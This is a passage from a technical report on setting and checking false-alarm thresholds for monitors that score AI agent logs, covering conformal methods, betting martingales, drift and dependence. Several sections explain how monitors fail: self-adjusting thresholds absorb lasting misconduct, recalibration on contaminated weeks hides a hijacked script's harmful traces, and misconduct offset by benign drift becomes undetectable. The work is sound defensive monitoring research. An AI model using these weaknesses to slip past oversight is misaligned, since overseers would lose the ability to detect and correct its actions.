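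They also prove that no method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm can reliably detect every change that comes early in a stream. If the agents' behaviour changes after the first twenty traces, those twenty are the only ones in the stream that show the old behaviour, however long the team waits. The team can avoid this problem by starting the ranking with its calibration logs.

### Thresholds retuned during deployment

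A team that runs a monitor for a year will also want to change it. Suppose the team sets a new threshold every week, each time with 95% confidence that the FPR is below a stated bound. If the failures are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 52 bounds is wrong.

Dubey and Huo's scheme lets a team make any number of changes while limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment. They designed it for a question-answering system that returns a set of possible answers, and a miss occurs when the set doesn't contain the correct answer. Each version of the system has an allowance, an upper bound on its miss rate, calculated with the same Beta method that bounds the FPR of a threshold.

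The operator chooses the new version, using anything seen so far, and only then collects fresh labelled data to set its threshold and allowance. Every attempt uses up part of a fixed calibration budget, even if the operator discards the result. With at most 52 attempts, each can use 1/52 of the budget. If the number of attempts is unlimited, attempt r can use a share of 6/(π²r²), because these shares add up to 1.

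A single betting process then runs through all the versions without ever starting again. After question t, its wealth is

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × [1 + λₜ(Mₜ − bₜ)],

where Mₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, bₜ is the allowance, and λₜ is a stake between 0 and 1/bₜ that the operator fixes before the question arrives. If the miss rate is within the allowance, the wealth is not expected to grow. The operator raises an alarm when it reaches 1/δₑ, where δₑ is a second budget. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most δₑ as long as all the allowances are correct. The calibration budget covers the chance that one of them is wrong, so the total chance is at most the sum of the two budgets.

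The same scheme could track a monitor's FPR. The team would set Mₜ to 1 for each false alarm and would only have to review the alerts, since a trace without an alert can't be a false alarm. With a total budget of 5%, split equally between calibration and betting, and about 50,000 fresh traces for each new threshold, the allowance for a threshold at the 500th largest score would be 1.15%. The bound for a single threshold at 95% confidence is 1.07%, so covering a year of weekly changes would raise the allowance by about 40 false alarms a week. If the true FPR then rose to 2%, betting with the best possible stake would raise an alarm after about 1,400 traces, or five hours, plus the time for reviews.

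Dubey and Huo's result for late labels covers a single version of the system and requires that the delay not depend on whether there was a miss. Those reviews break the second condition, because the team knows at once that an unflagged trace isn't a false alarm but has to wait for a verdict on a flagged one. Before any change of version, the team could meet that condition by updating the wealth for every trace exactly one day after it arrives, provided that reviewers always finish within the day.

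Dubey and Huo tested the scheme on saved scores from Qwen2.5, an open language model, answering multiple-choice questions. After 500 questions, most of the simulated deployments switched to a single subject. With a total error budget of 5%, all 210 deployments in which the switch pushed the miss rate above the allowance raised an alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 with a harmless switch or no switch did. The 432 deployments drew on the same questions and thresholds, so they provide less evidence than 432 separate ones would.

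Other experiments deliberately violated the conditions for the guarantees. When the operator switched to a smaller model but still set the threshold from the old model's scores, the miss rate rose to 16.4% against a target of 10%. Fresh calibration kept it at 9.9%. When the operator set the allowance after seeing each outcome, the chance of a false alarm was 15% instead of the intended 5%.

Keeping the wealth through every change greatly improved detection. In simulations with a new version every 100 questions and a miss rate 4 percentage points above the allowance, the scheme detected the problem in 99.9% of runs. Two valid alternatives, which started a new betting process for each version and divided the error budget among the processes, detected it in 0.6% and 4.5%. Smaller excesses were harder to detect. With an allowance of 10% and a true miss rate of 12.3%, one variant of the scheme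 raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in 60% of runs, while classical detectors that knew the new miss rate in advance did so in more than 90%. But the classical detectors' thresholds were tuned for 5,000 questions. When Dubey and Huo ran these detectors for 20,000 questions without any change, they raised false alarms in 19% to 27% of runs, compared with 3.6% for the scheme.

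## How drift and dependence in agent logs break the guarantees

Nearly every bound so far assumes that new benign traces are interchangeable with old ones, but in the logs of a working agent they usually aren't. Drift makes new traces differ from old ones, and dependence between traces means that a large log contains less information than its size suggests.

| What happens in the logs | Step of the argument that fails |
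|---|---|
| The agent's model or instructions change | A new benign score is no longer equally likely to hold any rank, because a different agent produced the calibration scores |
| The agent gets new tools | New traces contain activity that no calibration trace contained, and may all rank at the very top |
| Users and tasks change | Each kind of task may score as before, but the mix changes, and with it the share above the threshold |
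| One trace contains many steps | Step scores are not separate draws, so a rate per step does not give a rate per trace |
| One user or script produces many traces | The traces are not independent, so the Beta bound and similar bounds are too optimistic |
| People or agents respond to alerts | Later scores depend on earlier alerts, so a p-value may not be valid given the past, as online methods require |

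The team can freeze its monitor, but that does not freeze the agent or the people who use it.

### How fast agent traffic changes

An agent's users and tasks can change quickly, as they did for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. At a steady rate, that is nearly 8% a week, so at least 45% of the users at the end of an eight-week log would not have been using Codex at the start. Growth was fastest among people who weren't developers. Tasks also got longer. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users gave Codex at least one task that a model estimated would have taken an experienced person eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did.

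Longer tasks raise the false alarm rate of a monitor that scores every step. Suppose the team calibrated the monitor to an FPR of 1% on ten-step traces with independent steps. If a tenth of the traces then grew to 100 steps, their FPR would be 9.6%, and the overall FPR would rise to about 1.9%. Real steps are not independent. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) points out that an agent's decisions build on one another, so an early mistake spreads through the rest of the run. One odd step could raise the scores of many later ones.

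Recalibrating the threshold only when the team updates the agent may not be enough. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts 32,000 to 91,000 job interviews a week, close to the traffic in the running example. Reviewers rated 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that critical failures, such as dropped sessions, rose from 2.8% of interviews to 6.3% in May and fell to 2.5% in August.

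The largest jump in overall quality came in late May, seven weeks after the last update to the live system, and nothing in the change log explained it. Somebody may have changed a setting outside the code repository, or the vendor may have updated a model without changing its name. A shift in the mix of interviews may also have contributed, since the share for software roles rose from 17% to 27% between March and May. A team that recalibrated only after its own updates would have missed this jump. However, these are ratings of call quality, not suspicion scores, and 14 batches are too few to estimate the pace of change reliably.

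An alert can change the traces that follow it. Suppose a false alarm ends the session, the user restarts the task, and each new trace has an 80% chance of raising another false alarm. Each original false alarm then becomes five on average, so 500 a week become 2,500.

### How far a shift can move the false alarm rate

Total variation distance measures how much two distributions differ. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Let P be the distribution of the calibration scores and Q the distribution of new benign scores. At any threshold, the share of Q above it exceeds the share of P above it by at most this distance. A threshold calibrated for a target α therefore has an average FPR of at most

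α + d(P, Q),

where d is the total variation distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives this simple form, in which all the calibration scores come from one distribution.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a bound that makes no assumption about how the scores relate to one another. Let S be the sequence of n calibration scores followed by the new score, and let Sⁱ be the same sequence with the new score and the i-th score swapped. Then the average FPR is at most

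α + [d(S, S¹) + d(S, S²) + … + d(S, Sⁿ)] / (n + 1).

If the scores are exchangeable, swapping two of them doesn't change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero. If they are independent but drifting, each term is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the i-th score and the new score.

Suppose the team's traffic in any two weeks differs by half a percentage point for each week they are apart. If the team calibrates on all eight weeks, the average distance to the following week is 2.25 points, and the bound for a 1% target is 1% + 2 × 2.25%, or 5.5%. If it calibrates on only the latest week, the simple form applies and gives 1.5%.

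Some kinds of change bring the true FPR closer to the bound than others. The table compares these changes for a week of about 50,000 benign traces. In the case where all scores rise, the scores are assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Change in benign traces | Distance | False alarms a week, 1% target: bound | Actual | False alarms a week, 1 in 50,000 target: bound | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
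| None | 0 | 500 | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| All scores rise by 0.1 standard deviations | 4.0% | 2,500 | 650 | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations | 19.7% | 10,400 | 1,700 | 9,900 | 8 |
| 1% of traces use a new tool and all score above the threshold | 1.0% | 1,000 | 995 | 501 | 501 |

The bound is far too pessimistic when all scores rise slightly, but almost exact in the more worrying case, when a small group of new traces all score high. At a target FPR of 1%, the new tool doubles the number of false alarms, which the team could tolerate for a while. At a target of 1 in 50,000, it multiplies them by 500. One new benign trace a week scoring above the strict threshold would be enough to double the FPR, and a new backup script that runs every night would produce seven a week.

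Barber and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed addition to the error rate can be large relative to an extremely low target. They also give a bound that multiplies the target by a factor instead, but it requires stronger assumptions about how the data are contaminated.

The team can't get around this by measuring the distance, because that is impractical without knowing both distributions. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves a tighter version of the bound that needs only the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities over any range of scores. That difference is easier to estimate, but with 50,000 traces the DKW inequality would limit the error to about 0.6 percentage points at best, which is 300 times a target of 1 in 50,000. Counting false alarms doesn't help much either, because if the rate had doubled from one to two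 a week, the team would still see one or none in 41% of weeks.

Drift affects the FPR only if it changes the monitor's scores. If users switch to another programming language and the scores don't depend on the language, the FPR stays the same. Drift can also lower the FPR, in which case the team gets fewer false alarms but probably misses more harmful traces.

### One threshold on different traffic

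*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large these shifts are in practice. The researchers trained a small recurrent network to detect cyber misuse by reading the internal activations of Beam, a large language model, at every token. They set its thresholds so that it flagged at most 1% or at most 5% of the benign traces in a validation set, then left the thresholds fixed.

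| Benign traffic | Number | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real coding sessions (SWE-chat) | 3,217 | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Synthetic traces from automated red teaming | 1,413 | 0.21% | 2.48% |
| Traces from deployment | 1,818 | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| Single cybersecurity requests (CyberSecEval) | 750 | 2.00% | 5.73% |
| Cybersecurity conversations from the vendor Handshake | 166 | 3.61% | 9.64% |
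| Agent traces from the vendor Gray Swan | 57 | 1.75% | 19.30% |

(The counts for the synthetic, Handshake and Gray Swan traces were calculated from the published percentages.) On the whole held-out test set, which mixed synthetic, deployment and vendor traces in about the same proportions as the validation set, the monitor flagged 0.98% and 5.44%. The thresholds were therefore well calibrated for the mix but badly for most of its parts. The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain because it is based on 11 flagged traces, but even without it the rates at the 5% setting differ by a factor of 17.

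With 50,000 benign traces a week, the 1% setting would produce about 45 false alarms if all the traces were like the coding sessions, 660 if they were like the deployment traces and 1,800 if they were like the Handshake conversations. A change in the mix of traffic alone can move the rate. If 10% of a company's traffic were security work with the Handshake rate and the rest were ordinary coding, the FPR would be 0.44%. If security work grew to 20%, the FPR would rise to 0.79%. These datasets show how much the type of traffic matters, but not how fast a real rate would drift, because they are not successive weeks from one company.

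Other monitors have missed their targets by more. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It set thresholds for a 5% FPR using 200 prompts from a curated dataset. On prompts from real chat users, one detector's FPR was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model it was reading.

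*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a monitor on the replies of AI agents, which is closer to the setting of agent logs. The monitor's threshold raised no alerts on 192 calibration replies from either of two models. If those replies had been independent and typical of later ones, the FPR would have been at most about 1.5% with 95% confidence. After the wording of the requests and the format of the source material changed, the monitor flagged 7.8% of one model's benign replies and 35.9% of the other's. By comparison, Gao's probe, which reached 18.7% against a 10% target, looks fairly ordinary.

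### Eight weeks are only eight observations

Dependence can undermine a guarantee even without long-run drift, because traces from the same week, user or script tend to resemble one another.

The usual way to measure this is the effective sample size, the number of independent traces that would give an equally precise estimate. If n traces come in groups of m, and two traces from the same group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

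n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Suppose the team's FPR averages 1% but varies from week to week, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The correlation between false alarms on two traces from the same week is then only about 0.0009. But each week has 50,000 traces, so the 400,000 traces estimate the average FPR only as precisely as about 8,600 independent ones would. The standard error is 0.11 percentage points instead of 0.016. Ten times as much traffic in each week would hardly reduce it, because the team would still have seen only eight weeks.

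In the cyber-misuse data, treating the 1,413 benign synthetic traces as independent would give a standard error of 0.41 percentage points at the 5% setting. Alfano and colleagues kept related traces together in their calculation and got 0.70, so the 1,413 traces gave about as much precision as 490 independent ones.

A few heavy users can have the same effect. Johnston and colleagues report that on one day in June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours, while an employee at the 99th percentile had agents running for a combined 71 hours. If one such person's script produces 1,000 nearly identical traces a week, either almost none or almost all of them will raise an alert. A small edit to the script could raise the team's false alarms from 500 a week to 1,500.

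Dependence can break even the average guarantee. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the traces in any one week get nearly the same score, and the weeks are exchangeable. The threshold for the top 1% of eight weeks then lies among the scores of the highest week. A ninth week has a 1 in 9 chance of scoring higher than that, in which case nearly all of its 50,000 traces raise alerts. The average FPR is therefore about 11% instead of the 1% target, even though the threshold was set on 400,000 traces. Real weeks are much more alike than this, but the team can't learn how much they differ by collecting more traces from the same eight weeks.

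The same limit applies when the team asks whether a whole week is unusual. Suppose the ninth week has 700 alerts and none of the first eight had more than 590. If all traces were independent and the usual count were 500, 700 would be nine standard deviations too high. With the week as the unit, the team knows only that the newest of nine weeks has the highest count, so the conformal p-value is 1/9, or 0.11, the lowest value possible with nine weeks. Even that value assumes the weeks are exchangeable. If alerts grow steadily, the newest week will almost always have the highest count.

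The choice of what to count as an independent unit can reverse a conclusion. Zhang and Esposito compared two batches of interviews from before an April update with two batches from after it. The rise in quality had a p-value of 0.008 when they treated the recordings as independent and 0.29 when they grouped them by batch. They concluded that no test with four batches is reliable. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, ran about 3.5 million simulated episodes to evaluate a fault detector but counted only 20 independent units, the distinct components that could fail. The detector raised no false alarms on any of the 20, so they could say with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate was below 13.9%.

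Weekly monitoring has shown both drift and dependence at once. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports that thresholds set on early weeks for a nominal 1% false alarm rate raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks, which contained more extreme users than any calibration week.

### A monitor that raised an alarm in every run

Ville's inequality gives test martingales a guarantee that holds for as long as the monitor runs, but they too need exchangeable scores. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested one where that assumption was doubtful, inside a working system that forecast time series such as electricity use, road traffic and weather. The results come from forecasting data, not agent logs, but a monitor for agents could easily be tied to the system it watches in the same way.

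Three fixed forecasting models made the predictions. A Kalman filter, a small adaptive program, corrected them and adjusted itself as the true values came in. The score at each step was the size of the filter's error relative to the size the filter predicted. Han and Qu ranked each score against a sliding window of the last 250 to get a conformal p-value, then averaged 19 power martingales with different settings of ε. When this average, called the wealth, reached 20, the monitor raised an alarm, reset the wealth to 1 and made the filter adapt faster. If the scores were exchangeable, the standard guarantee would limit the chance of any alarm in a run to 5%.

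| Data | Runs with at least one alarm | Expected at a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable synthetic scores | 0 or 1 of 60 in each condition | At most 3 |
| Five real forecasting streams | 135 of 135 | At most about 7 |
| Whole system on synthetic data without drift | 60 of 60 | At most 3 |

On the exchangeable scores, the monitor behaved as it should, even in runs of 52,117 steps and with scores that had very heavy tails. This makes a programming error or the sliding window an unlikely explanation for the alarms on real data. Each of the real runs had between 18 and 1,340 alarms. (The 135 runs combine five streams with three forecasting models, three versions of the system and three random seeds, so they are much weaker evidence than 135 separate streams would be.)

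Some of the alarms on real data may have been correct, since Han and Qu did not claim that the streams were free of drift. They also ran a drift-free control, giving the whole system artificial data made of a smooth, fixed pattern plus independent noise. In each run, the monitor still raised its first alarm within 67 steps and raised between 33 and 42 alarms in total. The scores came from a filter that kept adjusting itself, partly in response to the alarms, and this was enough to make the scores non-exchangeable. Han and Qu could not determine which part of the feedback loop was responsible.

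Changing the detector didn't help. CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts detectors, run on the p-values from the real streams with alarm thresholds from 1,000 to 100,000, both raised alarms in all 135 runs. At a threshold of 10,000, the Shiryaev-Roberts detector raised a median of 320 alarms per run, whereas it would have raised between one and five on exchangeable data.

The alarms also did damage. During a short disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept the filter in its fast-adapting state. With one forecasting model, the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as without the monitor. With the other two, the corrections diverged in all six runs. Han and Qu then tested each part of the response separately. Partly resetting the filter's estimate of its own uncertainty after an alarm alone reproduced the divergence in all six runs, while the other parts did little harm.

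A safety team would build a similar loop if each drift alarm automatically changed the agent's permissions, the monitor's prompt or the threshold. Before relying on a martingale, the team could run it twice on benign logs, once in their original order and once shuffled. If it raises alarms only in the original order, the cause is drift or dependence, not a mistake in the code. Barber and colleagues made this comparison for ordinary conformal prediction on Australian electricity data. With a target error rate of 10%, the actual rate was 14.8% in the original order and 10.1% after shuffling. This test can't reproduce the effects of responding to alarms, so the team would also have to test the whole loop on simulated traffic, as Han and Qu did.

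### True alarms about drift, false alarms about misconduct

When a company gives its agents a new tool, a drift alarm can be correct even though every trace is benign. The alarms that followed harmless changes in Dubey and Huo's simulations were of this kind. Such an alarm is a false alarm if it is taken as a sign of misconduct.

Zhu and Chang's simulation shows how this can distort an error count. They ran a fault-free system at three levels of demand, with a drift detector whose reference data came from one of those levels. The detector raised alarms in 0 of 15 tests at that level, and in 15 of 15 and 14 of 15 at the other two, where demand had changed. Counting all 29 alarms as false because the system had no faults would give a false alarm rate of 64% across the 45 tests.

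Making a drift detector less sensitive doesn't necessarily prevent misleading alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) tuned several detectors until they raised no alarms on unchanged data. Those that track a model's errors still raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, wrongly implying that the model needed retraining.

Harmless changes are also likely to be much more common than outbreaks of misconduct. Suppose the company in the running example has one noticeable harmless change a week, such as a release or a large new customer, and one noticeable outbreak of misconduct a year. A perfect drift detector would raise 53 alarms a year, all for real drift, but 52 of them (98%) would be false alarms about misconduct.

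A narrower test can reduce irrelevant alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests only for changes that make a model's performance much worse than it was before deployment. A safety team could similarly test whether its FPR has risen above the target. That test would not be triggered by a new tool that the monitor scores correctly. However, a higher FPR means only that the monitor is flagging a larger share of benign work.

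The team should therefore count drift alarms separately from alerts on traces and treat them as a reason to check the threshold. Zhu and Chang use them as a signal that the reference data are out of date. Recalibrating automatically would be risky because misconduct might be causing the drift. If a hijacked script adds 200 harmful traces a week and the team sets a strict new threshold on that week's raw logs, those traces will fill the top ranks, and the monitor will miss most of the harmful traces that follow.

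## Calibration methods for logs that change

A team whose traffic keeps changing can move its threshold to follow the traffic, or keep the threshold fixed and test whether it still works. Moving the threshold keeps the review queue at a steady length, but misconduct that persists can end up counted as normal. Testing a fixed threshold avoids this problem, but the most informative tests need reviewers' verdicts.

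### Calibrating on whole past weeks

Pooling the traces from several weeks hides how much the weeks differ. A team can instead treat each past week as a single unit, run the whole monitoring procedure on it as if it were new, and record the result.

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar tried this on WildChat, a public log of chatbot conversations. Each week, the monitor looked for groups of accounts that seemed to be working together to copy the chatbot's model. The target false alarm rate was 1%, but thresholds fixed on early weeks had produced a rate of 12%.

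Khilar found that building artificial benign weeks from randomly drawn accounts also makes the threshold too low. Real users act in clusters, for instance when students share a homework deadline or a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. Random draws break up these clusters, just as shuffling breaks up bursts. In a separate simulation with strongly clustered users, random draws gave two detectors false alarm rates of 31% and 100%, while calibration on whole periods gave 0.6%.

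Whole past weeks worked better, especially when the monitor compared each one with a lagged reference, which here means the traffic of the four weeks before it. The threshold then comes from the highest weekly scores. Slow changes in what people ask about largely cancel, because the monitor compares every week, old or new, with the month just before it. Khilar first tested this with a 5% target on samples of 100 and 500 accounts:

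| Calibration | False alarms, 100 accounts | False alarms, 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed on early weeks | 18.8% | 56.2% |
| Recent whole weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Recent whole weeks, lagged reference | 3.4% | 28.7% |

False alarm rates on the larger samples stayed far above the target even with the better methods. When Khilar later used all of each week's active accounts and a 1% target, one detector had a false alarm rate of 0.7% and the others had rates between 2.9% and 14.2%. The successful detector's score was a ratio comparing how strongly a group's messages clustered by broad topic with how strongly they clustered as near-duplicates. A change in the week's overall traffic affected both parts of the ratio, so its effect largely cancelled out. A safety team can similarly track the share of traces that raise alerts instead of the number, so that growth in traffic alone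 doesn't look like a change.

Khilar had made many design choices using those weeks, and so froze the detectors and ran them once on 17 later weeks. The three main detectors had false alarm rates of 1.8% to 1.9%, against a target of 1%. With a different model for turning messages into numbers, the rates were between 0% and 1.3%. Khilar advises providers to plan for about twice the target rate, but even that figure is uncertain because the false alarms came from only two or three of the 17 weeks. In the earlier tests, one detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples of accounts, but the samples came from just 24 weeks, so its true rate could have been as high as about 12%.

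The team in the running example could test its threshold in a similar way. For each of weeks two to eight, it would set the threshold at the top 1% of the previous week and measure what share of the new week exceeded it. The seven shares might be 0.8%, 0.9%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.1%, 1.2% and 1.6%. If the week-to-week changes are exchangeable, the coming week's share has at most a 1 in 8 chance of being the highest of the eight. The team can then be 87.5% confident that next week's share will be at most 1.6%, or 800 false alarms.

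This assumption is weaker than requiring the weeks themselves to be exchangeable. Scores can rise steadily for months, as long as each week's change resembles the others. But if the company gives its agents a new tool for the first time in week nine, the seven earlier changes are little help in predicting the effect. Similarly, *ConfGuard* calibrated a monitor on machines that wore out smoothly and used it on machines that switched between modes of operation. The monitor rejected 4.0% of clean data on average, within the 5% target, but the rate reached 6.1% in one repetition. The monitor also becomes less likely to detect misconduct that builds up gradually during the past weeks, because the threshold rises with it.

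### Giving recent or similar traces more weight

Instead of choosing which weeks to use, the team can use all of them and count recent traces more heavily. Barber and colleagues give each calibration trace a weight between 0 and 1, such as 1 for last week's traces and 0.5 for those of the week before. The p-value of a new score s becomes

p = (1 + total weight of old scores ≥ s) / (1 + total weight of all old scores).

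If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. The bound on the FPR from the last section also becomes a weighted average:

α + [w₁d(S, S¹) + … + wₙd(S, Sⁿ)] / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

Here wᵢ is the weight of trace i, and the distances are the same as before. The bound is lowest when the traces that differ most from the new one have little weight.

Suppose again that traffic in any two weeks differs by half a percentage point for each week they are apart. With equal weights on all eight weeks, the bound for a 1% target was 5.5%. If each week has half the weight of the week after it, the bound falls to about 3.0%. Using only the latest week would lower the bound further but leave fewer traces for calibration. The smallest possible p-value would then be about 1 in 50,000, compared with about 1 in 99,600 for the halved weights, which add up to about 99,600. At a target of 1 in 50,000,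 the bounds for equal and halved weights are both far too loose to be useful.

Weights can also depend on the kind of task a trace records. Suppose security work grows from 10% to 20% of traffic while the scores for each kind of task stay the same. The team gives each security trace a weight of 2, because these traces are now twice as common, and each other trace a weight of 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. The weighted calibration logs have the same mix of tasks as the new traffic, so a threshold set on them is valid for that traffic. The team can count the kinds of task in recent traffic without knowing which traces are harmful. Weighting works only for kinds of task that already appear in the calibration logs. As Hennhöfer and colleagues write, it addresses shifts "with overlap", and it cannot correct for arbitrary changes in how traces score.

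When a kind of task was rare in the calibration logs but is common now, the weights become very uneven. Suppose only 50 of 50,000 calibration traces came from a tool that now accounts for 10% of traffic. Each of those 50 traces gets a weight of 100. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 50,000 to about 4,600.

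Even an effective sample size of 4,600 is too high for the new tool. In this version of the method, the new trace's own weight replaces the 1 in the numerator and denominator of the p-value. A trace from the new tool has a weight of 100, so its p-value can't fall below about 100/50,100, or 1 in 501. With a target false-alarm rate of 1 in 50,000, no trace from that tool could raise an alert, however suspicious it looked. Hennhöfer and Preisach warn about this effect and treat the effective sample size only as a rough diagnostic, partly because it doesn't show how much weight lies in the upper tail of the scores.

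Even if each trace's weighted p-value is valid, the BH procedure may not control the FDR. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that BH may still work well in practice, but exact control generally requires a procedure designed for weighted p-values, such as Weighted Conformalized Selection by Jin and Candès.

An algorithm can also set the weights. In *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) monitored signals such as web traffic and sensor readings. A pretrained model forecast each value, and the size of its error was the suspicion score. After every ten observations, the algorithm adjusted the weights to bring the recent p-values closer to an even spread between 0 and 1. It also kept the total weight above 99 so p-values could still get as low as 1%.

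The learned weights gave an average FPR of 7.7% on seven collections of signals with the forecasting model Chronos, compared with 11.1% for an unweighted conformal method. The average gap between nominal and actual rates was 2.5 percentage points instead of 3.8. These results are encouraging but don't show that a team could meet a target FPR, because Martinez Gil and colleagues used the true labels to choose the threshold that gave each method its best detection score. The FPRs also varied more between collections than between the two methods. The weighted bound in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) is for weights fixed in advance, so it does not directly cover weights learned from earlier scores.

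The greater concern for a safety team is that the weights can adapt to a lasting anomaly. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method detects a change in the scores and then quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution, which they count as an advantage because it reduces the number of alarms. But if an agent began leaking data and kept doing so, the same adaptation would make the leaks look normal.

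### Adjusting the threshold after every trace

Adaptive conformal inference updates the threshold continuously and needs no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès designed it for predictions given as a range, where an error is an outcome outside the range (*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, 2021). For a monitor, the corresponding error is a false alarm.

The team keeps a working level αₜ and flags trace t if its p-value among recent traces is at or below αₜ. After each benign trace, it sets

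αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target, errₜ is 1 if the trace raised an alert and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. Each false alarm lowers the level and so makes the next one less likely, while every other benign trace raises the level slightly. The team needs a verdict on every alert, and it has to assume that traces without an alert are benign.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T benign traces,

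α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ × (αT − number of false alarms).

The level can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the monitor flags nothing, so the level rises, and above 1 the monitor flags everything, so the level falls. The left-hand side therefore stays small while T grows. Dividing by γT gives

|share of false alarms − α| ≤ [max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] / (γT).

This holds for any sequence of traces, even one designed to break it. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments. With that step size and a target of 1%, the margin after one week is 0.4 percentage points, so the team would get between 300 and 700 false alarms. After one hour, the margin is 66 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

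Gibbs and Candès's adaptive method guarantees only the average error rate over the stream, which Barber and Tibshirani (2025) point out in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* is weaker than the usual guarantee. A monitor that flagged every trace for one hour in a hundred and none otherwise would have a long-run rate of 1%. Gibbs and Candès note that a large step size can cause such swings, while a small one makes the method slow to adapt. On stock market data, their method kept the error rate over two-year windows close to its 10% target, while a fixed level missed it badly at times, including during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose the four stocks in the main comparison because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method also did well on the other eight.

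With a target of one false alarm per 50,000 traces and a step size of 0.005, a single false alarm lowers the level from 0.00002 to about −0.005. Each quiet trace then raises it by only 0.0000001, so the monitor can't flag anything for the next 49,800 traces, or almost a week. A smaller step would shorten this pause, but the long-run bound would take even longer to become useful.

### What a steady alert rate can hide

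If reviewers are too slow to give a verdict on every alert, a team can run the same rule without verdicts by counting every alert as an error. The rule then fixes the share of traces that raise alerts. At a target of 1%, the monitor flags about 500 traces a week in the long run. This caps the number of false alarms, which can't exceed the number of alerts, but it doesn't limit the FDP, because even a monitor that output random numbers would flag 500 traces a week.

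Harmful traces now affect the threshold as well. Suppose the working level is 1% and three extremely suspicious traces arrive in a row. Each alert lowers the level by almost half a percentage point, so it is below zero after the third. The monitor then flags nothing for the next 97 traces, or about 20 minutes, even if all of them are harmful.

Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, calculates how much evidence a lasting change can produce under such a rule. Atarmla's version moves the threshold directly. Each alert raises it by η(1 − α) and each quiet trace lowers it by ηα, where η is a step size in units of the score. Over any period, then,

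alerts above the expected number = change in the threshold / η.

If every score rises by δ and stays there, the threshold eventually rises by δ too. The change therefore causes δ/η extra alerts in total, to within one alert, however long it lasts. Once the threshold has caught up, the alert rate returns to its target.

Suppose the benign scores in the running example follow a standard normal distribution and η is 0.05, the value in most of Atarmla's simulations. If a change raises every score by one standard deviation, the team gets 20 extra alerts in total, within about a day if the change is sudden and spread over the week if it is gradual. In one of Atarmla's simulations, with a target of 10%, a sudden rise of four standard deviations temporarily pushed the alert rate to 26%, while a slow rise of eight standard deviations never pushed it above 14%.

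A small group of very suspicious traces produces even fewer extra alerts. Suppose a hijacked script adds 200 harmful traces a week, all with very high scores. Under a fixed threshold, the queue would grow from 500 alerts to 700. Under the self-adjusting rule, the threshold rises by only 0.18 standard deviations to bring the queue back to 500, and the team sees about four extra alerts in total. The monitor still flags the 200 harmful traces, but it stops flagging about 200 benign traces that score just above the old threshold, along with any harmful traces in that range. The FDP (the share of alerts that are false) falls from 99% to about 60%, but the team could learn this only from verdicts, because the number of alerts looks normal.

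The team can still detect drift from the alert count if it judges the count against the right range of chance variation. With a fixed threshold and independent traces, chance alone gives the weekly count a standard deviation of about 22. The self-adjusting rule corrects for every surplus, so the standard deviation is only about 3, and 20 extra alerts would stand out. Atarmla simulated a drift that added 1.6 percentage points to the alert rate. A detector that used the narrower range for the self-adjusting rule caught the drift in every run, while one that used the fixed-threshold range caught it in 12% of runs. Neither raised a false alarm in 40 runs without drift. A simpler check is to plot the threshold, since every lasting change in the scores shows up there.

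No analysis of the scores can fully solve this problem. Suppose the team wants its monitor to tolerate benign drift of up to 0.1 standard deviations a week in either direction. If benign scores fall by 0.1 a week while misconduct pushes all scores up by 0.2, the net rise of 0.1 a week looks exactly like tolerable drift. Atarmla proves that any detector with a 5% false alarm rate under every tolerable drift then has at most a 5% chance of detecting the misconduct, however long it runs. This is a worst case, because it requires benign drift to offset part of the misconduct's effect. Verdicts on individual traces could still reveal the misconduct.

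### Testing whether the threshold still holds

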